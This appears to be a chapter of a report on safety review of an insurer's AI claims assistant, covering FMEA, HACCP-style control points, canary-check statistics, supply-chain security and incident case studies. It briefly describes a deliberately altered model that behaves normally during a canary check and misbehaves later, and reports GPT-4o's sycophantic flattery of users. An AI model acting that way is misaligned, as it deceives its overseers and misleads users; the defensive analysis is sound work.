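Better arithmetic doesn't help much if the scores depend on who gives them. For *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited two teams of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff from two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Both teams followed the same steps with the same leader to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics.

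Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. None of the top five was the same. The products on one list added up to 3,589 and those on the other to 11,585. If the trust had acted on every failure with a product of at least 168, it would have had 3 failures to address using one team's scores and 34 using the other's. The teams also gave significantly different severity scores to the failures they shared, so ranking by severity would not have removed the disagreement.

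In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021) tested the scoring more directly. Staff at two American cancer centres wrote one list of 87 possible failures in a radiation treatment, which each centre then scored separately. The centres shared 6 of their top 20. Two random selections of 20 from the same list would share between four and five on average. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the centres work. For example, one measured the radiation dose during treatment for every patient, while the other had stopped doing so. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been justified, but either way it is a reason not to copy another company's ranking.

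Two teams at a hospital pharmacy in Sri Lanka agreed somewhat better on the failures themselves. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) says that 69 of the 90 failures the teams listed were common to both, but its table shows only 24 shared failures, about half of each list. The teams' scores still differed. One team gave 36 out of a possible 100 to a pharmacist copying the wrong dose onto a label, and the other gave it 6.

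The antibiotic teams also overlooked failures that had already happened. Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents in three years of the trust's reports, and nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, including seven missed doses. Hospital staff don't report every incident, so the reports are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong, but they did show what the teams had left out. The insurer should read its own incident reports before it scores anything.

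Some evidence suggests that people agree more on severity or on broad risk groups. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, medical physicists agreed more on severity than on occurrence or detection, and the scores varied more once radiation therapists joined. In *2014 AAPM Spring Clinical Meeting* (2014), a radiotherapy team sorted 81 steps into high, intermediate and low risk, and after discussion recommended moving only ten. But this was one team reviewing its own groups, which is much easier than getting two teams to agree.

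Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, advise against using FMEA to rank failures numerically, although they consider it valuable to map the process together. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes their estimate that FMEA takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours of staff time.

The insurer's team, which has already done the mapping, could use FMEA to complete its list of failures and sort them into three bands of severity without multiplying ratings. Each member should choose the bands alone before the group discusses the differences. If the claims handler rates a wrongly closed claim as severe and the engineers don't, the handler may know something about customers that the engineers need to hear.

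### Critical control points in food safety

Reviewers can't identify the critical control points by severity alone, because a later check may reliably catch a severe failure. Food producers use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which takes later checks into account. It concentrates on controlling a few production steps instead of relying mainly on tests of the finished food.

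The international food standards body sets out the method in Codex's *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022). Its definition of a critical control point is close to FAO's but covers only significant hazards, those reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level without control. The seven principles are:

1. Analyse the hazards and identify measures to control them.
2. Determine the critical control points.
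3. Set critical limits, with evidence that they work.
4. Monitor each critical control point.
5. Decide in advance what to do when a measurement breaks a limit.
6. Validate the whole plan, then keep verifying that it works.
7. Keep records.

Validation means collecting evidence beforehand that a control can do its job. Verification means checking later that it is doing it.

To find the critical points, the producer asks up to four questions at each step where a significant hazard occurs:

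- **Q1.** Can general good practice control the hazard at this step? If so, the step is not critical.
- **Q2.** Does a specific control for the hazard exist at this step? If not, the step is not critical, and the producer looks at later steps.
- **Q3.** Will a later step prevent the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level? If so, the later step should be the critical one.
- **Q4.** Can this step do so? If so, it is critical. If not, the producer has to change the step, the process or the product.

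In a food factory, general good practice includes cleaning and staff hygiene, and Codex warns that HACCP won't be effective without them. In a deployment, good practice would include software updates, backups and ordinary password rules.

### Three points of the claims assistant

The insurer's team can put the same questions to the release manager's approval, the canary check and the output filter.

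| | Approval | Canary check | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A version that fails on most questions enters a release | A version that gives many harmful answers reaches both servers | An answer contains another customer's details |
| Q1: Is good practice enough? | No | No | No |
| Q2: Is there a control here? | Yes, the manager can reject the version | Yes, the check can stop the release | Yes, the filter can block the answer |
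| Q3: Will a later step control it? | Yes, the canary check | No, a rollback comes after the harm has spread | No, the customer has already read it |
| Q4: Can this step control it? | Not needed | Yes, if it counts harmful answers | Yes, if tests show that it catches nearly all of them |
| Result | Not critical | Critical | Critical |

If somebody has altered the model on purpose, it might answer normally during the canary check and misbehave later, so the answer to Q3 becomes "no". The answer to Q4 is also "no" until the insurer removes the maintenance account's permission to write to the registry. After that, the approval is a critical control point for deliberately altered models, but still not for models that obviously don't work.

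Q3 requires the most judgement because most deployment checks catch only some of what they should, whereas a cooking step either reaches the right temperature for long enough or doesn't. Codex treats two steps as critical if they control a hazard together. This makes sense for the alert and the rollback, because neither can end a bad release without the other. If the team applied the rule to every pair of partial checks, however, nearly every step would be critical again. The team should decide beforehand how much a later check has to catch before Q3 counts as "yes", preferably using test results. Two teams could still disagree, as the hospital teams did, but they would be disagreeing about one specific question.

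### Where the comparison with food fails

A limit that works against accidents, or against salmonella in an oven, may fail against an attacker who knows about it. For example, an attacker can find out how long the canary check lasts and design an altered model to behave well until it ends. For deliberate attacks, the insurer has to rely more on controlling who can change the model and the check.

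A food product also changes less often than an AI deployment. A producer can establish the right cooking time and use it for years. Codex calls for a review after any change that could affect safety, such as a new ingredient or new equipment. If the insurer releases a new model every week, it would need a review every week, and a full review would take longer than that.

The team could decide in advance which changes reopen the analysis. A new supplier, a new tool or permission to change more claims should send the team back to the four questions. A routine update could go through the existing checks, but the updated model may be able to do something its developers didn't plan. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional hazard analysis suits systems that don't learn or develop new abilities, and that AI may not meet this condition. If tests show a new ability, the team should reopen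 the analysis even if the engineers considered the update minor.

Limits also need different evidence. A food producer can take them from regulations, published research or an oven manufacturer, but the insurer will probably have to work out its own limit for harmful answers and recheck it when the questions or the model change.

### A measure, a limit, an owner and a response

Each critical point needs something to measure, a critical limit, a person responsible and a response agreed in advance. An instruction like "Watch the filter closely" specifies none of these. The team might start with the following plan for three points, which includes the approval because of the risk of deliberate alteration.

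| Control point | Measure | Critical limit | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Daily comparison of who can write to the registry with the approved list | Any identity not on the list | Head of security | Stop releases, remove the permission and examine every version written since the last clean comparison |
| Canary check | Harmful answers among 2,600 from the new version | Six | Release manager | Stop the release, restore the old version and contact affected customers |
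| Output filter | Test answers containing invented personal details, sent every ten minutes | Any test answer that gets through | Engineer on duty | Stop the assistant's answers and examine those sent since the last successful test |

The owner needs enough authority to carry out the response. If the release manager has to find a director before stopping a release, the director is the real owner and should know that. Codex also requires someone other than the person doing the monitoring to verify that it works.

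The response has to address any harm already done as well as fix the fault. Under Codex, if continuous monitoring shows a broken limit, any food in production at the time is potentially unsafe. If monitoring is not continuous, the producer has to work out which food the fault may have affected. Similarly, when the insurer's filter fails a test, up to ten minutes of earlier answers may contain personal details. Testing once a day would be cheaper, but the insurer would then have to examine a day's answers after a failed test.

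### Working out the canary limit

The limit of six harmful answers comes from a calculation. An error rate would miss fluent but harmful answers, so suppose that a program flags suspicious answers for claims handlers to read, and that they normally find harm in 0.1 per cent of all answers. The insurer wants to know if a new version raises the rate to 0.3 per cent.

In 2,600 answers, the average number of harmful ones would be:

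normal version: 2,600 × 0.001 = 2.6

worse version: 2,600 × 0.003 = 7.8

The actual number varies by chance. If harmful answers are rare and independent of each other, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* of them when the average is *m*:

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

To find the chance of a false alarm, the team adds the chances of zero to five harmful answers for the normal version and subtracts the total from 1:

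1 − (0.074 + 0.193 + 0.251 + 0.218 + 0.141 + 0.074) = 0.049

A normal version would therefore cause an alarm about 5 per cent of the time. The same calculation with an average of 7.8 gives 0.79, so the check would catch the worse version about 79 per cent of the time. Moving the limit by one answer makes a noticeable difference:

| Alarm at | False alarms | Worse versions caught | False alarms a year, with weekly releases |
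|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 12% | 89% | 6.4 |
| Six | 5% | 79% | 2.5 |
| Seven | 2% | 66% | 0.9 |

The choice depends on the consequences of each mistake. A false alarm delays a release and takes up staff time, while a miss sends every customer to a model that does three times as much harm, so the insurer might reasonably prefer five. But if staff get used to false alarms, they may start to ignore real ones.

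A larger sample improves both figures. With 5,200 answers and an alarm at ten, false alarms fall to about 4 per cent and the check catches about 95 per cent of worse versions. A sample of 1,000, the minimum the team had set for the error rate, is too small to check for harmful answers, because an alarm at four would catch only about 35 per cent of worse versions. A company with few customers may have to run the canary check for longer or replay old questions to the new model before any customer uses it.

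The result also affects the fault tree, in which the team assumed that the canary check misses one bad version in 20. The check would miss about one in five versions that triple the rate of harm. If every bad version were this hard to spot, the chance of a loss per release, leaving out the maintenance account, would rise from 0.000038 to about 0.00016.

These figures depend on several assumptions. If the normal rate is really 0.15 per cent, false alarms rise to about 20 per cent. If the program and the handlers miss half of the harmful answers in a worse version, the check catches that version only about 20 per cent of the time. One customer who asks the same question ten times can also produce a cluster of harmful answers, which the formula doesn't allow for. The insurer can reduce some of these problems by counting harmful answers from the old version over the same hours, since an unusual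 day would affect both versions.

After an alarm, someone has to read the harmful answers and find out what caused them before the version gets another try. Simply running the check a second time would raise a worse version's chance of passing at least once from 21 per cent to 38 per cent.

Results below the limit are useful too. Codex advises producers to adjust a process when measurements are moving towards a limit. If three releases in a row had four, five and five harmful answers, all three would pass, but together they would have 14 harmful answers in 7,800. At the normal rate, the chance of 14 or more is only about 3 per cent, so the release manager should investigate before the fourth release.

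### When the check itself stops working

The insurer needs to decide in advance what happens if the output filter crashes or the program that flags harmful answers takes too long to respond. A check fails closed if the activity stops until the check works again, and fails open if the activity continues without it.

It is fairly clear from the losses the managers named earlier that the output filter should fail closed. They count an interruption as a loss only if it lasts for more than a day, but they count a single leaked record as a loss immediately. If the filter normally blocks one answer in 2,000 because it contains another customer's details, failing open would let through about one leak for every 2,000 answers. While the filter is down, customers could see replies that staff have written in advance. A service that people rely on in an emergency might reasonably fail open instead.

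The canary check should also fail closed, which usually does little harm because the old version keeps answering. The delay does more harm when the new version fixes something urgent, such as a leak. The insurer could then let two named people approve a release without the check, provided that the permission expires after a few hours and someone reads a sample of the answers.

Rollback needs a different rule because a broken canary check would keep a harmful version in place if an earlier version had to pass the check again before returning to service. The insurer should let a tested combination of model and settings return without a new check, but the servers should still confirm that they have loaded the right files.

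Attackers can exploit either choice. They can overload a filter that fails open to get harmful answers through, or overload one that fails closed to stop the service. The insurer can make both attacks harder by limiting how many questions each customer can send and by running a second copy of the filter, but the second copy will not help if the same input crashes both copies.

Sometimes a check fails open even though nobody decided that it should. The canary check did this when it approved version 8 using answers from version 7. A programmer may also tell the software to ignore an error so that customers don't have to wait, without realising that this skips a safety check. For each critical point, the team should ask the engineers what happens if the check returns no result, a late result or an empty one.

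## Reviewing how models, prompts and settings reach production

Suppose the insurer's next release, version 9, contains new weights, a rewritten system prompt and a wider range for the claim-change alert. The weights came from the supplier, a product manager wrote the prompt, and an engineer changed the alert. A reviewer can follow each change from its source to the customers, asking at each step who could have altered it and who would have noticed.

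| Step | What the reviewer inspects | Evidence that counts | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | The list of libraries and how the build chooses versions | Exact versions, each with a fingerprint | The build installs whatever is newest that day |
| Build machines | The tools that run there and the credentials within their reach | A fresh machine for each build, with release credentials kept elsewhere | A test tool can read the credential that publishes releases |
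| Model files | Every file in the model's folder | The server refuses formats that can run code | A setting lets a model bring its own scripts |
| Registry | The live list of who can write to it | The list matches the approved one | Someone can overwrite a version after approval |
| Signature | What it covers and where the servers check it | A log entry for a file the server refused | The server notes that a signature is missing and loads the file anyway |
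| Approval | What the approver saw | Test results tied to the fingerprints of the exact files | The manager approves a version number, and the files change afterwards |
| Staged release | Which kinds of change go through it | Release records for the latest prompt and settings changes | A prompt edit reaches every customer at once |
| Version consistency | What each server is running | Fingerprints reported by the servers themselves | A server has the new prompt and the old model |
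| Rollback | What it restores and how long it takes | A timed rollback of a complete release | The old weights come back, but the new prompt stays |

A written policy is weak evidence that any of these steps happens, because it describes what the insurer intends. Records of the last few releases are better evidence, particularly if one was an emergency release, when people are most tempted to skip a step.

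### Dependencies and build machines

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts its downloads at over 95 million a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the public repository most Python developers install packages from. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that installed them.

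LiteLLM's developers write that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, a secondary source from Shi's AI Notebook, gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. The download count is plausible, since 95 million downloads a month is about 100,000 every 46 minutes. We can't infer from it how many companies lost credentials, because an automated build can download the same package many times a day.

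The attackers had a credential that let them publish under LiteLLM's name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the credential's exposure to a compromise of Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as a security check in their release pipeline, so its compromise gave the attackers a way in. Asking what the scanner could read would have been more useful to a reviewer than asking only whether the pipeline included a security scan.

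According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a Turkish university's copy of the developers' notice, people who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image pins its dependencies. Pinning means naming the exact version of each library, so a new release on PyPI changes nothing until someone chooses to adopt it. Recording each package's fingerprint as well is safer, because the build then also rejects a different file with the same version number.

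Short-lived publishing credentials would probably have helped too. The same campaign hit a package from Telnyx, a communications company, and Akamai reports that Telnyx then switched to PyPI's Trusted Publishing. This gives a named release pipeline a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no long-lived one to steal. It wouldn't stop an attacker who controlled a step inside that pipeline while it was publishing, which is a reason to run scanners and tests on a separate machine. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a similar change, a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter gates, which produced its first clean version by 30 March.

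For version 9, the insurer should pin its libraries, keep its own copies of them and remove the release credential from any machine that runs outside tools. It could also wait a few days before adopting a new library version, which would have avoided both altered versions of LiteLLM but would also delay security fixes.

### Model files and the registry

Safer formats than pickle, such as safetensors, hold only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. They cannot contain hidden code, although the numbers can still make the model misbehave.

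A model usually arrives as a folder that contains more than the weights. Other files tell the server how to split text into pieces or arrange a conversation, and some models come with Python scripts that the loading program will run if a setting permits it. The reviewer should therefore check the whole folder and find out what the loading program does with each kind of file. If the supplier offers only pickle, the insurer has to open the file once to convert it, preferably on a machine with no credentials or network connection.

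Even after the maintenance account loses write access to the registry, the insurer still needs a rule that nobody can overwrite an existing version. If the model team corrects version 9 after its tests, the corrected files should become version 10. Otherwise the test results would apply to files that no longer exist.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a program calculates the file's fingerprint and combines it with a secret number, called a private key, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to this fingerprint and was made with the private key. If the file changes after signing, the check fails.

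A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it, but not that the file was good at the time.

| Problem | Does the signature check catch it? | What else the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights after signing | Yes | Servers that refuse the file |
| Someone alters the weights before signing | No | A record of where the weights came from |
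| A thief uses the private key | No | A key that people can use but not copy, and a log of each use |
| Someone sends an old signed version with a known flaw | No | A list of the versions servers may load |
| Someone changes only the prompt | Only if the signature covers the prompt | One signature for the whole release |
| The model gives harmful answers | No | Tests and a canary check |

The reviewer also has to check what causes the insurer's software to sign a version. If the pipeline automatically signs whatever the registry lists as approved, the maintenance account could have used its old permission to write a false approval and get a valid signature for the altered model. If the release manager has to sign with a key the account cannot use, a false approval alone will not get the model signed.

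A published fingerprint without a signature gives less protection. LiteLLM's developers posted fingerprints for the versions they had verified, which lets users detect a damaged or substituted file. But an attacker who can change both the file and the page that lists its fingerprint can make the fingerprint match the substituted file.

### Build provenance and model signing

Build provenance is a signed record that identifies a file, the source code it was built from and the build service that built it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sorts builds into levels by how hard this record is to forge.

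| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies provenance | Mistakes are easier to find, but anyone could forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Forging it means attacking the service or finding a flaw in it |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from build steps | One compromised build cannot easily alter another or sign false records |

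The record helps only if someone checks it against what they expected. For a library, the insurer would check that the source came from the project's own repository and that the project's usual build service produced the package. The Mozilla.ai post stresses the danger of packages that don't match their published source, and the LiteLLM compromise shows why. An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can upload a package, but can't use that credential to produce a level 3 record from the real build service. An installer that required such a record could have refused the package.

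SLSA's build levels don't cover the quality of the source code. If an employee adds a harmful line to the repository, the build service will build it and accurately record that it did. A separate source track covers how a project controls and reviews changes to its code. Each library also has its own provenance, so a level 3 build can still contain a library that nobody has checked.

OpenSSF wrote SLSA for software builds, which take minutes and which a second party can often repeat. Few companies can retrain a large model to check whether they get the same weights. But the insurer only adapts its supplier's model, and it can record the original weights, training data, code and settings for that step. It should at least be able to say which supplier version it adapted to make version 9.

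For the weights, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and published a specification for the format that summer. The software calculates a fingerprint for every file in the model's folder and signs the list of fingerprints. It stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. Signers can use their own key, a company certificate, or the Sigstore service, which links a short-lived certificate to a login and records the signature in a public log.

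One signature covers a whole folder, which may hold hundreds of gigabytes in dozens of files, including the small configuration files that people forget. It gives the insurer the integrity and identity checks described above but does not assess the model's behaviour or training data. A supplier has to sign the model before the insurer can run these checks, so the insurer should ask for signatures while negotiating the contract. The insurer can sign its own adapted versions whether or not the supplier signs.

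### An approval that overruled the testers

OpenAI had many checks in place when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version so that staff can compare their reactions with those of other users. Despite these checks, the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

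The events took less than a week:

1. The fixed tests looked good and the users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. No test measured sycophancy.
2. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday.
3. By Sunday, staff could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
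4. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The hands-on trials were a control point that partly worked, but managers overruled it. They had no comparable measurement to weigh against the good numbers, because research on related problems was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

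The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and staff used the same kind of rating to judge the test, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. OpenAI says only that the test lacked the right signals, but this looks like the common-cause problem from the fault tree, because training and testing shared one flawed measure.

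Within days of the incident, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and offer an optional early trial of some updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to say how many good releases the new rule would delay.

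The insurer could give its claims handlers a similar role. Handlers would read a sample of version 9's answers, and if one objected, the release manager could still approve the version, but only with a written reason and a second signature. The handlers should read answers from the complete version, because OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

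### Prompt changes that avoided review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its existing review process for prompts. xAI did not say who made the change or how. When users asked, Grok's replies blamed a rogue employee, but those replies are not evidence of who edited the prompt.

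So xAI did have a review process for prompt changes, and someone bypassed it. At least one person or program must have been able to change the live prompt without approval, and a red team can look for such permissions in advance. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Earlier, in February, Fortune (2025) reported that users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI attributed it to an employee, said the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and thought the system was working as it should. Open prompts helped people find the instruction, but only after it had gone live, so publishing prompts could not replace approving changes before release.

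The May repairs didn't prevent another failure in July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a change in code that feeds into Grok. The change brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Mandatory review of prompt edits might not have caught it, since the edit was to code. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the behaviour did not appear in the history of its published prompts, which staff updated by hand.

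The insurer's approved prompt could differ in the same way from the prompt the model receives, because software assembles the final text from several pieces. Each server should therefore calculate a fingerprint of the assembled standing instructions, excluding the customer's question, and should not start if that fingerprint differs from the approved one. Engineers should also delete old instructions from the live system, because a later change can reactivate them.

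### Settings that reached every machine at once

A settings file can do as much damage as new software, as an older case shows. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security program runs deep inside its customers' computers, sent out a file of new detection rules. More than 8 million Windows systems then crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024).

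CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition behind the rules allowed for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and the program crashed when it tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike's validator for such files was also written for 21 values. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike wrote that it had relied on its earlier tests, the validator and previous successful releases. None of these had involved running the program with a rule that needed the missing value.

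The Stack points out that CrowdStrike tried new versions of its program on its own staff and on early adopters, and let customers choose which of their machines received the latest one, but did none of this for its rules. Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made the program check the length of the list, began releasing rules in stages and let customers decide where and when to install them.

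Sixteen months later, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, had a similar failure with a file for a machine-learning model. The model estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. It uses about 60 features, or traits of a request, and a file lists them. Cloudflare replaced this file on all its machines every few minutes because bots change their behaviour quickly. Cloudflare (2025) gives this sequence for 18 November:

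| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change permissions in a database, and a program that reads it starts to get duplicate entries |
| 11:28 | The oversized file reaches customers' traffic and errors begin |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the fault, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | They start work on restoring an earlier file |
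| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place everywhere and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

The software on each machine had room for 200 features. When the file exceeded that limit, the software stopped with an error instead of keeping the previous file. Cloudflare writes that the file doubled in size. Doubling would give only about 120 features, so its account does not fully explain the growth.

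The failure was detected in three minutes, but finding the cause took about two hours. Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Staging the database change gave no protection because each resulting file still went everywhere at once. In an older version of Cloudflare's software, the fault caused no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned away real people.

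Cloudflare later acknowledged that it had tested and staged its software releases but not its configuration changes. Cloudflare (2026) describes a new system that releases settings in stages, monitors the results and automatically reverses bad changes. If a machine can't read a new file, it now keeps the last good one. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented the November outage. That is credible for the same fault, since a file that fails on a small part of the network would no longer reach the rest, but Cloudflare is assessing its own work.

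The wider alert range in version 9 could escape review in the same way, because it looks minor and an engineer can probably change it from a dashboard. If the range is far too wide, nobody will be alerted when a model closes claims wrongly. The insurer should put this change through the registry, the approval and the first server, as it does with the weights. The reviewer should also ask about files that programs write, such as an automatically updated list of blocked phrases. These need one check when they are created and another when a server loads them, because nobody reads them in between.

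### Keeping versions together, and going back

The simplest way to put prompts and settings through the same gates as the weights is to release them all together. If each approval already names the safeguards tested with a version, the insurer can extend it into a release list that also includes the prompt and the base image, with a fingerprint for every item. The release manager signs the list, and servers accept only complete releases. An engineer who wants to change one sentence of the prompt then has to create version 9.1, which reuses the other files.

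During a staged release, the two servers run different versions on purpose. Consistency then means that each server runs one complete approved release and each conversation stays on one server. A server that has loaded version 9's weights should not answer questions until it has also loaded that version's prompt and filter.

The rollback job also uses the list to find what to restore. A reviewer should check that version 8's weights, prompt and settings still exist, that the supplier's contract still allows their use, and that the job can run while the main pipeline is broken. OpenAI took about 24 hours over its rollback to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The insurer's fault tree allows only an hour, so a 24-hour rollback would count as a failure even if it worked. Keeping version 8 ready on a spare server would shorten the wait, but the insurer would have to pay for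 that server. The next stage of the review has to run a drill to measure how long the rollback actually takes.

OpenAI's emergency prompt change on the Sunday night suggests a quicker first step. A prompt can reduce harm within minutes, but that speed also makes an unreviewed prompt dangerous. The insurer could write and approve a prompt in advance that instructs the assistant to answer only general questions, so that engineers could switch to it immediately in an emergency. The insurer should also remove the tool's permission to change claims, because a model may not follow its prompt.

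### What more gates cost

Every gate delays releases, including those that fix a fault already hurting people. Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in retraining, where leaving a degraded model in service causes harm but updating it may introduce new failures.

Cloudflare's second outage is evidence against skipping the gates for urgent fixes. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, its engineers rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change was released without staging and took down 28 per cent of the applications on the network for about 25 minutes. But Cloudflare also found that its own access controls had slowed the repair in both outages, because engineers couldn't reach the tools they needed. It has since set up backup access to 18 important services.

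A rough calculation can help the insurer decide how long an urgent fix should wait. Suppose the fix has a 1 in 50 chance of containing a mistake that would expose 500 customers' records. Full gates take two days and catch 80 per cent of such mistakes, and a shortened set takes six hours and catches half. The expected number of exposed records is

(records exposed per day × days of waiting) + (chance of an uncaught mistake × 500)

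| Flaw already exposes | Full gates | Short gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 records a day | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 10 records a day | 20 + 2 = 22 | 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 40 records a day | 80 + 2 = 82 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

These numbers are invented, and the insurer would have to guess most of them in a real emergency. The short gates do well in the first two rows because an hour or two on one server catches the mistakes that break everything immediately. In the last row, releasing without gates seems best only if the flaw has to stay open while the fix is checked. Usually the insurer can switch off the claims-database tool during the checks, and customers will have to telephone about their claims for a day.

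Automation also reduces the delay that staged releases add. Cloudflare reports that one of its systems went through more than 50 staged releases in seven days, starting with customers who don't pay. Much of the delay in a release comes from waiting for people, so the insurer might keep human approval for new weights, prompts and permissions, and let software check routine library updates.

Some gates don't make a release safer, and every gate is a program or person with some access to the release, as LiteLLM's developers found with their scanner. Before adding a gate, the team should ask which failure it would catch that the existing ones miss, and what an attacker could do with its permissions.

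Library updates need a separate rule, because a waiting period protects against altered packages but also delays genuine fixes. The insurer could wait a week before installing ordinary updates, and only a few hours when an independent security notice confirms that a fix is urgent. The package's own release notes aren't enough confirmation, because an attacker who can publish the package can also write the notes.

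## Reviewing the running service and what it shares

Version 9 can pass every gate in the release process and still serve customers badly, because the running service also depends on things outside the release, such as the rule that assigns questions to servers, the login system and the engineer on duty. The insurer's team can examine most of these before launch and should check them again once customers have been using the assistant for a few weeks.

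The team is mainly looking for hidden dependence, where parts that look separate on the map rely on something that nobody drew.

| Part | Review question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of hidden dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request routing | What decides which server answers, and who can change it? | A log that names the server and the routing rule for each answer | Customers who ask the same question get answers of different quality |
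| Servers | Can one server carry the whole load? | A load test at the busiest rate with one server off | Both servers restart at the same moment |
| Isolation between workloads | What can two isolated workloads both reach? | The live network settings for each workload | Every workload can write to the same store |
| Input and output filters | What do customers get if a filter stops? | The log of a rehearsal with the filter off | The filter fails whenever the database does |
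| Tool permissions | What is the most the tool can do if the model sends it the worst possible request? | A refused request in the log | The tool relies on the model to name the right customer |
| Credentials | What could somebody do with this one? | A list of its users and the date someone last replaced it | Replacing it breaks something unrelated |
| Outside suppliers | Which suppliers rely on the same company? | Each supplier's own list of suppliers | The main supplier and the backup fail on the same day |
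| Monitoring | Would an alert arrive if the service's network failed? | An alert that reached a phone during such a failure | Monitoring and the service use the same login system |
| Authority to stop | Who can stop the service tonight without asking anyone? | The record of an earlier stop, with times | The stop control runs on the servers it is meant to stop |

### Filters, tools and credentials

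For the claims-database tool, the reviewer can assume that a customer has gotten the model to send the most harmful request it can. If the tool accepts any claim number from the model, that customer can open other people's claims. If the tool takes the customer's identity from the website's login and opens only that customer's claims, the same request does little harm. A limit of, say, 50 claim changes an hour across all customers would also cap the damage while the engineer on duty investigates.

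To block other people's personal details, the output filter must identify which details belong to the customer who is asking. If it looks these up in the claims database, a database fault disables the filter as well as the tool. Because the filter fails closed, the assistant then can't answer any question, even one about opening hours. The insurer could keep general answers available by having the filter block all personal details while the database is down.

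Credentials create a similar link. A server fetches its credentials from the secrets store when it starts, so if the store is down, running servers keep working but restarted ones can't. If a rollback restarts the servers, it also depends on the secrets store, and the insurer's fault tree omits this dependency.

### How quality can fall without an outage

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse, although the service was up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in the infrastructure.

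| Bug | Began | Affected requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| A wrong setting put stray characters into some answers | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, with no share given | Rollback on 2 September |
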